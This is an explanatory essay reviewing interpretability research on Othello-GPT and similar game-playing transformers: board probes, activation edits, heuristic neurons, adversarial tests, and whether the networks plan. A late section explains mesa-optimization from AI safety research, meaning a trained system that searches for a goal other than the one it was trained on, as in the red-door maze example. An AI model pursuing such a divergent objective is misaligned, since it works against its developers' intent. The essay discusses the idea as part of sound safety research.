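This illustrates a limitation that Li and colleagues point out. A move is legal if it traps discs in any one of eight directions. If it traps discs in two directions, flipping a disc in one line doesn't make the move illegal, so the map understates that line's importance. Similarly, when a move traps several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one gets a high score, because flipping a more distant one just closes the line sooner.

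For the synthetic model, the maps nearly always highlighted the squares that made the move legal and little else. Hazineh and colleagues made a similar map for their own network and included illegal moves. A move's score rose when an edit would make it legal and fell when an edit would make it illegal.

The championship model's maps highlighted many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal. Li and colleagues attribute this to expert play, which depends on features of the whole board. The maps support this explanation, but not the stronger conclusion that the network works out where a move would lead. A network that had learned only which moves strong players tend to make in each position would also depend on squares all over the board.

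### Are the edits only changing the legal moves?

In January 2023 gjm, a user of the online forum LessWrong, raised an objection in a post entitled *Large language models learn to represent the world*. In most positions, the set of legal moves reveals a good deal about the board. A probe can therefore partly reconstruct the board from the activations of any network that can find the legal moves, even if the network doesn't represent the board. If the probe works this way, an edit that changes its output may only replace one stored set of legal moves with another. The network would then output the new set, and the experiment would show only that the network can predict legal moves.

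The author could not refute this argument, but suggested checking whether probes do better in positions where the legal moves come closer to determining the board. The author conceded that the result would be hard to interpret, because the network probably works better early in the game anyway.

The linear edit answers the objection well. The vector that marks D4 as "mine" is the same in every position, but its correct effect on the legal moves depends on the other discs. After E3 and D3, it should remove C4 and add D2 and D6. In another position, it should add and remove different moves. One fixed vector can't contain all these sets of changes. The predictions are still almost entirely right, so later layers must be combining the edited square with the rest of the board.

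Edits in the last layers have no effect, which is further evidence that the probe's directions don't encode legal moves. If they did, changing them in those layers should have the most direct effect, because those layers are closest to the output.

Nanda and colleagues also compared how early the board and the legal moves appear in the network's layers. They looked for the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the network's final linear map, applied directly to that layer, gave the right legal moves. In the first half of the game, the complete board usually appeared in an earlier layer than the legal moves, the opposite of what we would expect if the probe inferred the board from those moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. The objection is therefore stronger for late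 positions, although the edits still worked there.

A weaker objection is harder to dismiss. The network may represent the board, but only in as much detail as it needs to find the legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by studying how trained networks learn new tasks. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained an Othello network further on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and examined how the resulting networks labelled other positions. If a network learns new tasks in terms of the board, it should give two move lists the same label when they lead to the same board, and often different labels when they don't.

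On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never trained on Othello did no worse, with 0.708 and 0.843. On pairs of different boards, the trained transformer scored 0.625 when the legal moves differed but only 0.458 when they were the same. Four other types of network showed the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves.

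They also trained networks to output the board itself. One type, Mamba, often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. It had recovered "enough of" the board, as they put it, to find the legal moves.

These results concern how a network adapts to a new task, not what it uses to predict moves. The labels are also random, so two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels. A network that stores the board square by square will have similar activations for both, and will tend to label them alike after only 100 examples. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike overall, which could account for some of the gap between 0.458 and 0.625. The score of 0.458 is still well above zero, so the transformer had not merged these boards completely.

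Vafa and colleagues' other tasks suggest that training on Othello does teach a network about the board. Prior training on move prediction raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at judging which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% at judging whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), a news article about the study, reported that the models "do badly at inferring what the overall arrangement of pieces on the board is". This is too strong for the transformer, because a linear probe can recover nearly the whole board from its activations. The study shows that a network can contain an accurate board without readily using it to learn every new task.

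### Decodable boards that resist editing

If a network keeps only what it needs for prediction, changing the rules should change what it keeps. Brodjian and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training the same eight-layer transformer on four versions of Othello. In two versions, a player must trap an opposing disc, as usual, while in the other two they only have to place a disc next to one of their own, including diagonally. In each pair, trapped discs flip in one version and keep their colour in the other.

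They used three kinds of edit. The *linear edit* makes the smallest change to one layer's activations that shifts the linear probe's output in the desired direction. The *gradient edit* follows Li and colleagues' method. The *inverse map* is a small network that does the reverse of a probe: it learns to produce activations from a board, and its output replaces the whole activation vector at one layer.

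To score an edit, Brodjian and colleagues looked only at squares whose legality should change. They measured the distance *d*<sub>new</sub> from the edited prediction to the correct one for the new board, and the distance *d*<sub>old</sub> to the correct one for the old board. The *edit index* is

(*d*<sub>old</sub> − *d*<sub>new</sub>) / (*d*<sub>old</sub> + *d*<sub>new</sub>)

The index is +1 if the prediction fits the new board perfectly and −1 if it still fits the old one. An edit counted as successful if the index reached at least +0.4 and the error over all moves fell by at least a quarter. Linear probes have a separate score, from 0 for always choosing the most common state of each square to 1 for no mistakes. The table gives these scores for a probe on the raw move list and one on the network, followed by the edit indices.

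| Rules | Probe on move list | Probe on network | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Every method worked on standard Othello, which confirms the earlier results on a newly trained network. With adjacent placement and flips, only the inverse map succeeded, and without flips nothing did. Meanwhile the board remained easy to decode throughout, and was easiest to decode in the version where editing failed most completely. (Some of the intermediate figures are unstable. The linear edit's index for both adjacent-placement games varied considerably between training runs.)

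In standard Othello, edits work well even when they produce an unreachable board. Unreachability therefore isn't the explanation, even though changing one disc's colour in the game without flips always produces an unreachable board, because the number of moves fixes how many discs each colour has.

Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern with the *causal state*, a concept from a field called computational mechanics. Two move lists *h* and *h*′ share a causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

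*h* ~ *h*′ if and only if *P*(future | *h*) = *P*(future | *h*′)

The causal state is the least information a network must track to predict perfectly. The board and the turn together always contain enough information, but the causal state may contain less.

Standard placement without flips is the clearest case. In that game each square always receives the same colour, so every game fills in the same checkerboard in a different order. A probe can work out every disc's colour from which squares are occupied and whose turn it is, and it scores 1.000 even on an untrained network. The network never needs to represent colour separately. No square ever holds a disc of the other colour in training, so the network cannot learn from the training data how to respond to the edit.

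With adjacent placement and no flips, colour does affect which moves are legal, so the failure is harder to explain. The network may not need to assemble a board, because a player's discs are the starting ones plus that player's earlier moves, and the legal squares are the empty ones next to those discs. However, an inverse map trained only on positions after move 20 achieved an index of +0.86. It also worked at nearby even-numbered moves, but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player was to move. In standard Othello, a single map works for the whole game. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that when the rules are complicated, few summaries simpler than the board predict equally well.

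They tested the idea directly in a second environment, Rayworld, where a network predicts the next view of two moving discs. When the viewpoint was fixed, linear and gradient edits to the discs' positions failed, with indices of +0.21 and −0.07. The researchers then made the network fix its internal state before it received the viewpoint for the next frame, so the state had to work for every possible view. The indices rose to +0.55 and +0.42. When the network could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the improvement disappeared, as the theory predicts.

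In Rayworld, an edit also lasted only briefly. On 32 test cases, one inverse-map edit to the standard Rayworld network gave an index of +0.61 for the next frame and −0.63 for the frame after that, because the network had returned to the original history. The edit persisted only when the researchers rewrote the earlier frames to agree with it. Othello-GPT also works from the whole move list at every turn, and the published Othello edits test only the next move.

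## What kind of world model the network has

Researchers call at least three different things a world model. One is a record of the current state. Another is a *forward model*, a mechanism that computes the next state from a state and an action, including states that are only imagined. The third is a compact set of rules that carries over to new cases. With *V* again for the rule that gives the legal moves and *U* for the rule that updates the board, they compare as follows:

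| Meaning | In Othello | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the state | The present board *B* | Which discs are "mine" now? |
| Forward model | *U*(*m*, *B*) for any board *B* | What would the board be if White played B5? |
| Compact rules | A short statement of *V* and *U* | Which moves are legal on a 10 by 10 board? |

Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean a record, which they distinguish from the forward model of reinforcement learning, where systems learn to act from rewards. Othello-GPT clearly has a world model by their definition.

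Mitchell sets a higher standard in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). Mitchell draws on three definitions from the literature and expects a world model to capture something causal about the world, to be abstract or compressed, to take little work to use, and to be relevant to the system's tasks. The essay also uses a scale from the MIT professor Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table gives answers only to the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier.

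In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell concludes that Othello-GPT's board is causal and relevant to its task, but that nobody has shown it to be abstract or efficient. The definition of a world model uses "causal" to mean that the model captures causes in the world, such as a move flipping a disc. The editing experiments show that the encoded board affects the network's predictions, which is a different sense of "causal". A network could rely on an accurate board without containing any general account of how moves change boards.

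The evidence for a forward model is weaker. When researchers edit the network's internal board into a position that no game produces, the network can still apply *V* to it, which goes beyond keeping a record. But these experiments check only the next prediction, so they don't test *U*. To test *U*, researchers would have to edit a disc, add a move whose flips depend on that disc, and check whether the next board follows from the edited one.

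### Why the network cannot keep updating one board

Othello-GPT finishes computing the boards for all the positions in a game at about the same layer, so it can't keep one board and update it after every move, as a person following the game does.

Suppose that every board is complete after the fifth layer, and take the opening E3, D3, C4. To compute that C4 flips the disc on D4, the network needs the colours of D4 (white) and E4 (black), which depend on the earlier flips. In the fifth layer, the vector at C4 can use only what the fourth layer produced at D3, so the finished board after D3 isn't available to it until the sixth. If the network used that finished board to compute the next one, the board after C4 would be ready in the sixth layer at the earliest, the next board in the seventh, and the one after that in the eighth and last layer, with most of the game still to come.

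No single component in the network can compute all the flips, because it would need its own earlier outputs as inputs. The network has to build each board from only partly computed information about the past.

### A bag of heuristics

In the summer of 2024, a group of student researchers in a training programme tried to find out how Othello-GPT gets from a list of moves to the legal next moves. They divided the problem into two steps: computing the board from the move list, and computing the legal moves from the board. They concluded that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and called these rules a "bag of heuristics".

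One simple rule, which Mitchell quotes, marks B4 as empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the move list. Another, in the first two layers, shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

This is a reasonable guess, because a disc played on A4 often traps discs on B4 and C4 against another on D4, and the trapped discs then belong to the player who has just moved. But the rule checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, not whose discs they are. Suppose the player moved to A4 to trap a disc on B5 against one on C6, and has no disc to close the line along row 4. Opposing discs on B4 and C4 are then not flipped, so they are "mine" for the player about to move, but the rule pushes the network towards "theirs". The students found that the network needs more layers to reach the right answer in such cases, but still reaches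 it.

They saw the same thing on a larger scale when they applied a probe to every layer. The encoded state of a square often moved towards one answer and then back, as we would expect if many fallible rules were adding up. However, they had trained the probe on only one layer, so some of the movement may come from the probe fitting the other layers poorly.

To learn how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, the students looked for neurons that detect *board patterns*. A pattern is a line that makes a move legal, made up of an empty square, then one or more opposing discs, then one of the player's own. They scored each neuron by F1, which is 1 only if the neuron is active in every position that contains one of its patterns and in no others. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99.

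The students counted 1,036 patterns in total. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that each served a single move detected 75.2% of them with an F1 above 0.99. With all neurons included and a threshold of 0.9, the share rose to 90.6%. (The total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four central squares, where nobody can ever play. The other 60 squares have 960 patterns between them, so if the students divided by 1,036, the true coverage is a little higher.)

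Switching off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and raised that of other squares by 0.03%. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. The students suggested that this helps even out the probabilities, since all legal moves are equally likely in random games.

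The word "heuristic" suits the first step better than the second. The rule about A4 is wrong in some positions, and the network is right overall only because other rules outweigh it. The 960 patterns have no such exceptions, because a move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is on the board. Neurons that detect these patterns almost perfectly come close to implementing *V* in full, though as a long list rather than a short rule.

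### Replies to the heuristics study

The students presented their conclusion as a best guess and did not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. One reader replied that a more systematic solution might not fit into a transformer of this size. The network has to build each board from partly computed boards, and a natural form for these is a board that is "probably right, according to some local rules". The network could instead finish the top half of the board before the bottom half, but that would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one half. A general rule such as "look along each line for opposing discs with one of your own at the end" also has to run for every square in the same pass. The network would need many copies of it, which may take no less capacity than a separate list for each square.

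If this is right, the bag of heuristics reflects the architecture more than a failure to learn. It would mean that we shouldn't have expected compact rules, but it wouldn't show that the network has them.

Mitchell compares a bag of heuristics to the epicycles of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements fairly well with a pile of special devices. Mitchell's example of something a bag of heuristics can't do is play on a 10 by 10 board. Nobody could run this test on Othello-GPT, because it has no tokens for the extra squares, but the point holds because a rule about A4, B4 and C4 is of no use anywhere else on the board. The students noted that the network, with 25 million parameters, may be far larger than the game requires and so have room for many special cases. Mitchell similarly suggests that people's limited memory and speed may force them to form more abstract models.

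In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how many neurons follow clear rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict its activity. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while removing the neurons caused a sharp drop in performance.

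Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that matched one particular pattern for a move. Outside the central 4 by 4 area, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% for the other pattern. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in most cases the move kept much of its probability, and the researchers conclude that they have missed other mechanisms.

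This is evidence against the idea that each neuron is one clean rule, but only mild evidence, because the trees could test at most four conditions in a row and a move that traps three discs depends on five squares. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Such circuits would be closer to an update rule than to a list of local guesses.

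Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for traces of the rules in the network's activations. They gave the synthetic model games containing an illegal move, which used an occupied square, trapped no opposing discs or would have been legal only for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and separate the three kinds of violation. A simpler detector, based on how much the activations changed from one turn to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%.

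A network with an accurate board and a list of patterns would probably produce such traces too, so they aren't evidence of a compact rule. Cao and colleagues make no causal claims. They found that the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58, so its full prediction becomes less reliable towards the end.

### The same board should allow the same future

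We can also test whether a network behaves as if it had a coherent world model, regardless of what is inside it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two such tests. They are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages which implies that two states are the same exactly when they allow the same continuations.

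The move lists "E3, F3, F4" and "F4, F3, E3" lead to the same board, on which White can play D3 or F5. The *compression* test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both lists, up to the end of the game, as a network with a coherent model should. The list "E3, D3, C4" leads to a different board, on which White can also play F5 but not D3, which is occupied. The *distinction* test checks whether the network finds such differences.

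Checking only whether a network predicts legal next moves would be a poor test of its world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program with no information about the board can always give each column a probability of one seventh and still predict a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two boards with different columns nearly full may allow the same next moves, with their legal moves differing only several moves later.

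For the compression test, the researchers took a board that two games had reached by different routes. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one move list, using only moves with a probability above 1%, and checked that every move also had a probability above 1% after the other list. A single violation counted as a failure. The distinction test has two scores. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the network's predictions reflect. On Li and colleagues' own networks, the scores were:

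| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model scores nearly perfectly, even though it is the network in which the students found a bag of heuristics, so incoherent parts can evidently produce coherent behaviour. However, the boards in the compression test came from 1,000 random games. Two such games seldom share a board after the first ten moves, so the test covers different openings but provides little evidence about different routes to a late position.

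The compression test is poorly suited to the championship model, which scored zero on it. In random games, every legal move has a probability well above the 1% threshold. Human players often avoid some legal moves, so a good predictor of their play gives many of those moves a probability near or below 1%. A small difference between two predictions can then put a move above the threshold in one and below it in the other. The order of moves may also carry information that the board doesn't about who is playing and what they will do next.

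In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the threshold, Vafa and colleagues let each network generate games but sometimes replaced its move with another legal one. Without these detours, all of the championship model's games were legal. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each move, 66% were legal, and with a 10% chance, only 5% were. For the synthetic model, at least 97% of games were legal under the same conditions, and at least 96% were legal when the replacement was the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability.

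The championship model's collapse is about what you would expect from its known error rate of 5.17%, since at that rate only about one game in twenty would get through 58 moves without an error. The detours also show that the errors disappear when the network follows its own preferred moves and return when it is forced to play other moves.

The same paper found this fragility in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. One trained on shortest paths gave valid directions 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another valid one. Quanta Magazine, in a 2025 article, uses the case to explain why a coherent model is worth having when heuristics already work so well: it is more robust. (The article describes the detours as blocked streets, but the experiment changed individual turns.)

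A network can behave coherently on one task without having learned compact rules. The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, in which Othello networks tended to group boards by their legal moves, also included a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. This transformer predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not trained on. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems, although Newton's law, a compact rule, would have served for both tasks.

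### Searching for sequences that cause mistakes

Random detours may miss a network's weak points. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for them deliberately in chess. They call a network *sound* if the move it chooses is valid after every legal sequence, so one counterexample disproves soundness.

Researchers trained 24 transformers with 12 layers each, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. An adversary then played White against each network from 1,000 openings, making only legal moves. The strongest version of the adversary tried every legal move and chose the one that led the network to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

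None of the 24 networks was sound. One trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games, but the strongest adversary caused it to make an error in 97.2% of attempts. That figure overstates the problem because it includes wrong predictions that the game had ended. Othello-GPT can't make this mistake because it has no end-of-game token. The adversary forced an illegal move in 44.5% of attempts, compared with 9.3% for an opponent that moved at random.

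Networks trained on large sets of human or computer games seemed more reliable, but as with the championship model, much of their apparent reliability came from staying in familiar positions. The one trained on 16 million human games failed in about 39% of attempts. This rose to 67% when games opened with 20 random legal moves, and to 86% with 60.

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the boards they decoded had no causal role in most of their networks. An adversary designed to make the decoded board as wrong as possible was fairly weak, and the change in activations that would most improve the decoded board was nearly perpendicular to the change that would most improve the prediction.

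This seems to contradict the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, but the probes read the last layer, where edits to Othello-GPT's board have no effect either. The chess results therefore don't show that boards in the middle layers are unused. Another of their findings is better evidence that a network can have an accurate record of the board and still misapply the rules. When this adversary forced an illegal move from the network trained on 10 million random games, the move was legal on the decoded board in only 14.4% of cases, so the activations usually contained enough information to rule it out.

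All these networks played chess, so we don't know how the synthetic Othello model would do against the strongest adversary. It did well with unlikely detours, but this is only limited evidence that it is robust, because Balogh and Jelasity found that this kind of attack was often no stronger than random moves.

### One board for several games

If Othello-GPT's internal board depended on one set of rules, a network trained on two games should need two kinds of internal board. Chawla and colleagues tested this by training networks on 40 million games, half from standard Othello and half from a variant. In *NoMidFlip*, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In *DelFlank*, players move next to one of their own discs, and trapped discs are removed from the board. *Iago* is standard Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

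They fitted separate linear probes for the two games in each network and compared the directions. For standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the cosine similarity was about 0.95. For DelFlank it was about 0.67, but rose above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation that best aligned the two sets. For Iago, the rotation raised it from 0.03 to 0.98. The same procedure brings random directions to only about 0.68, so rotation alone does not explain the match.

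The researchers also used one game's directions to change a disc in the other game, and the predicted moves changed almost as accurately as when they used the second game's own directions. When they rotated the activations from a standard game, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

Many move lists are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The network has to predict moves for both games until a move shows which one is being played. It represents most of the board the same way for both games, and uses different representations for squares where the two boards are likely to differ. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers then determines which rules apply. On lists that fit both games, 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in standard Othello. By steering the circuit,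 the researchers could raise this to 68% or lower it to 1%.

With DelFlank, the network represents the board of the more likely game more accurately from early on. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still fit standard Othello at move 10, so a move list that fits both games probably comes from standard Othello. On such lists, a probe for the DelFlank board was right about 67% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard board.

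These results show that the record has some of the abstraction Mitchell asks for, since the same format serves under different rules and different names for the squares. Lee and colleagues provide further evidence with an edit that keeps the vector for a square and swaps only the vector for its state. The edit left almost no errors, even when they changed several discs at once, though they tried many edit strengths for each position. However, Chawla and colleagues' networks saw 20 million games of each variant, so the experiment doesn't show that learning one game would help a network with rules it had never seen. They also trained each network only once, always with an equal mix of the two games.

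### What a planner would need

After E3, D3 and C4, White can play B3, B5, F3 or F5. A network with an accurate board and a way of applying *V* can find these four moves, which is all the synthetic model's task requires. A planner would also need to know what board each move would produce. B3 and B5 would each flip only the disc on C4, F3 would flip E3 and E4, and F5 would flip E4 and E5. A record of the current board does not include any of the four resulting boards.

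To choose between the moves by planning, a system has to compute some of these future boards, keep them separate from the present one, and compare them by some standard, such as how many discs White would have or how few replies Black would have. The comparison then has to determine the move. Chawla and colleagues' network partly holds two boards at once for NoMidFlip, but that is not enough for planning, because both boards are interpretations of the moves already made, not results of a move under consideration.

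Someone could use Othello-GPT to find the board after B5 by adding B5 to the move list, running the network again and reading the new board with a probe. A program that did this for every legal move, scored the resulting boards and played the best move would be a planner with Othello-GPT as its forward model. The network would only compute the board after each move. To plan internally, it would have to propose moves, compute the resulting boards, score them and choose a move in a single pass, before any of the candidate moves appeared in the list.

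## What internal search and goals would add

In Li's story about the crow, one friend cleans the windowsill and finds two kinds of birdseed in a grid that matches the last game. During the next game, the crow nudges a seed after each move and looks over the parts of the grid that determine which moves are legal. The other friend distracts the crow and rearranges the seeds, and the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The seeds stand for the board that probes decode from Othello-GPT, and rearranging them stands for editing that board.

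The essay in The Gradient concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, but may still not know what makes a good move or what it means to play a game. The seeds represent neither of these things. If the crow planned its moves, we might expect to find a second grid of seeds on the windowsill, showing the board after a move nobody had made yet, and some sign that the crow preferred some such grids to others.

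### Search, objectives and plans

The usual definitions come from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning algorithm is an optimizer that searches through plans.

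Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is optimized for, which is its purpose, from what it optimizes for, which is its goal. Every trained network has a purpose in this sense but may not have a goal.

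Training is also a search for network weights that reduce the loss. If the resulting network is an optimizer too, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". The *base objective* is the criterion used in training, and the *mesa-objective* is the criterion the network uses in its own search. "Mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, not a small agent hidden inside the network.

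The two objectives can differ because training selects only for good performance on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in those mazes is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors. This is why safety researchers want to know whether a network contains a search, not just whether it performs well.

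Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, defended the focus on internal workings on the podcast AXRP (2021). Researchers want to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which Hubinger said is hard without knowing what an optimizer looks like. A definition based on behaviour would not help much, because we can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some objective, even that of a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

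A plan is different from the search that may have produced it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, and a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network could have a plan without searching for one, for example by recognising a familiar position and recalling what usually follows.

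NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that people often search through constraints instead of listing complete plans and scoring each one. A chess player looks for threats, and each threat rules out many moves at once. Before choosing a destination, someone planning a long trip already knows that they will have to book a flight. *Searching for Search* describes search, at the most general level, as reducing a large set of candidates to one that satisfies some criterion.

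They also suggest a replaceable goal as a sign of internal search. A general-purpose search has to take its goal as an input rather than have it built into the procedure. The route-finding algorithm A\*, for instance, takes a destination as an input, so changing the destination changes the route it finds. If a network contained a search of this kind, researchers might be able to find the part that holds the goal, replace it, and see the same machinery search for something else. NicholasKees and janus expect even some networks trained with a single goal to work this way, because a search that splits a problem into smaller ones needs a new target for each.

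### Three programs with the same board

Three imaginary programs show what these definitions add to an accurate board. They play a miniature Othello on a board of 4 by 4 squares, with the usual rules. It is White's turn, and three squares are empty:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | empty | empty | black | black |
| **2** | white | black | black | white |
| **3** | white | black | black | white |
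| **4** | white | white | black | empty |

White has two legal moves. B1 flips three discs (B2, B3 and C2), while D4 flips only C4. A1 is illegal because no line from it traps a black disc.

The *lister* gives each legal move a probability of one half. The *greedy program* plays the move that flips the most discs, which is B1. The *look-ahead program* plays out every line to the end of the game, assumes each side plays its best moves, and picks the move that leaves White with the most discs.

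The look-ahead program chooses D4. If White plays B1, Black can reply at D4 and flip D2 and D3. White then has no legal move, so Black also takes A1 and wins 10 to 6. If White plays D4, Black has no legal move, so White moves again. Whichever square White picks, Black fills the last one and White wins 10 to 6.

All three programs hold the same board, so a perfect probe would read the same 16 squares from each. Editing the board could still tell them apart. Each of the two edits below leaves B1 and D4 as the only legal moves:

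| Program | Original board | B4 changed to black | D1 changed to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lister | B1 or D4, equally | B1 or D4, equally | B1 or D4, equally |
| Greedy | B1 (3 flips against 1) | D4 (2 flips against 1) | B1 (4 flips against 1) |
| Look-ahead | D4 | D4 | B1 or D4, equally |

Changing B4 affects only the greedy program, because B1 no longer flips two of its three discs. Changing D1 affects only the look-ahead program's choice, because Black can no longer answer B1 at D4 and White now wins by 13 to 3 after either move.

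These edits can't prove that a program looks ahead, because a simpler rule might give the same answers. D4 is a corner, so a program that always takes a corner when it can would also choose D4 on the original board. Changing D1 exposes this rule, because the program would still choose D4. But a longer list of rules could account for that change too.

A more direct test would change the future moves a program considers without changing its representation of the present board. When the look-ahead program considers B1, it has to represent Black's reply at D4 in some form. If researchers removed that reply from the calculation, Black's remaining reply at A1 would let White win by 10 to 6, and the program would rate B1 as highly as D4. This test can't be run on the lister or the greedy program because neither considers replies.

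Researchers could also replace the criterion without changing anything else in either program. If both programs tried to get as few discs as possible, the greedy program would switch to D4 and the look-ahead program to B1. The greedy program therefore meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer if it actually counts the flips for each move and compares the totals. It is a planner only in a very weak sense, because it evaluates the immediate result of each move and never considers the opponent's reply.

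The published edits to Othello-GPT resemble the edits to B4 and D1. But researchers chose the published edits to change which moves are legal, then checked whether the model's predictions changed to match, a test the lister would pass perfectly.

### Why random games give no reason to search

The synthetic model learned from games in which neither player was trying to win. The argument that its internal board is not evidence of search has four premises.

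**The best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.** Let *p* be the true probabilities of the next move and *q* the network's prediction. The average loss is

−Σ *p* log *q* = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p*‖*q*)

where *H*(*p*) is the unavoidable uncertainty about the next move and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when *q* = *p*. If the players choose among *n* legal moves at random, the best prediction is 1/*n* for each.

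The premise depends on how the researchers generated the games, and the descriptions differ. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are the completed games. Nanda describes the same data as games in which each move was a random choice among the legal ones. If every completed game were equally likely, as in the first description, a move that led to more possible games would be more probable, so the best prediction would depend on how the game could continue.

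After the opening E3, D3, for example, Black has five legal moves. White then has six replies to either C2 or C6, four to C4, and three to either C3 or C5, for a total of 22 continuations. If all 22 were equally likely, Black would play C2 with a probability of 6/22, or about 27%, and C3 with a probability of about 14%. If Black instead picks a legal move at random, each has a probability of 20%.

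Nanda's measurements support the second description. On unedited boards, the network's log probabilities for legal moves were almost exactly equal, whereas a network trained on uniformly sampled leaves should have learned to favour moves that allow more continuations. The phrase in the original paper therefore seems to be a loose description of random play, and the premise holds.

The board and whose turn it is determine the legal moves, so a network that has both needs nothing else from the move list to make this prediction. The same is nearly true for networks trained on two sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues give the best prediction for such a network as an average of two uniform distributions, one over each game's legal moves, weighted by how likely each game is. The network also has to work out which game it is following, but information about who is winning still would not improve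 its predictions.

**Weighing outcomes cannot improve the prediction.** This follows from the first two premises, and favoring the winning move would make the prediction worse. Suppose a network in the 4 by 4 position computed that D4 wins and gave it a probability of 0.9. A random player chooses B1 half the time, so the network's average loss would be −½ log 0.9 − ½ log 0.1, or about 1.20. The lister gives each move a probability of 0.5, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training on random games would therefore push the network away from any preference for good moves.

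The network might still benefit from computing future boards. Later positions in the sequence can draw on the vector at move 20, so the network could save some depth by working out in advance what a possible move 21 would flip. This would be a limited use of a forward model, but not a search for a good move, because the network would have no basis for ranking one possible board above another.

The probes and edits tested only whether the network represented the board and how that representation affected its predictions of legal moves. They did not test whether the network represented Black's next reply, the final score or the quality of a move.

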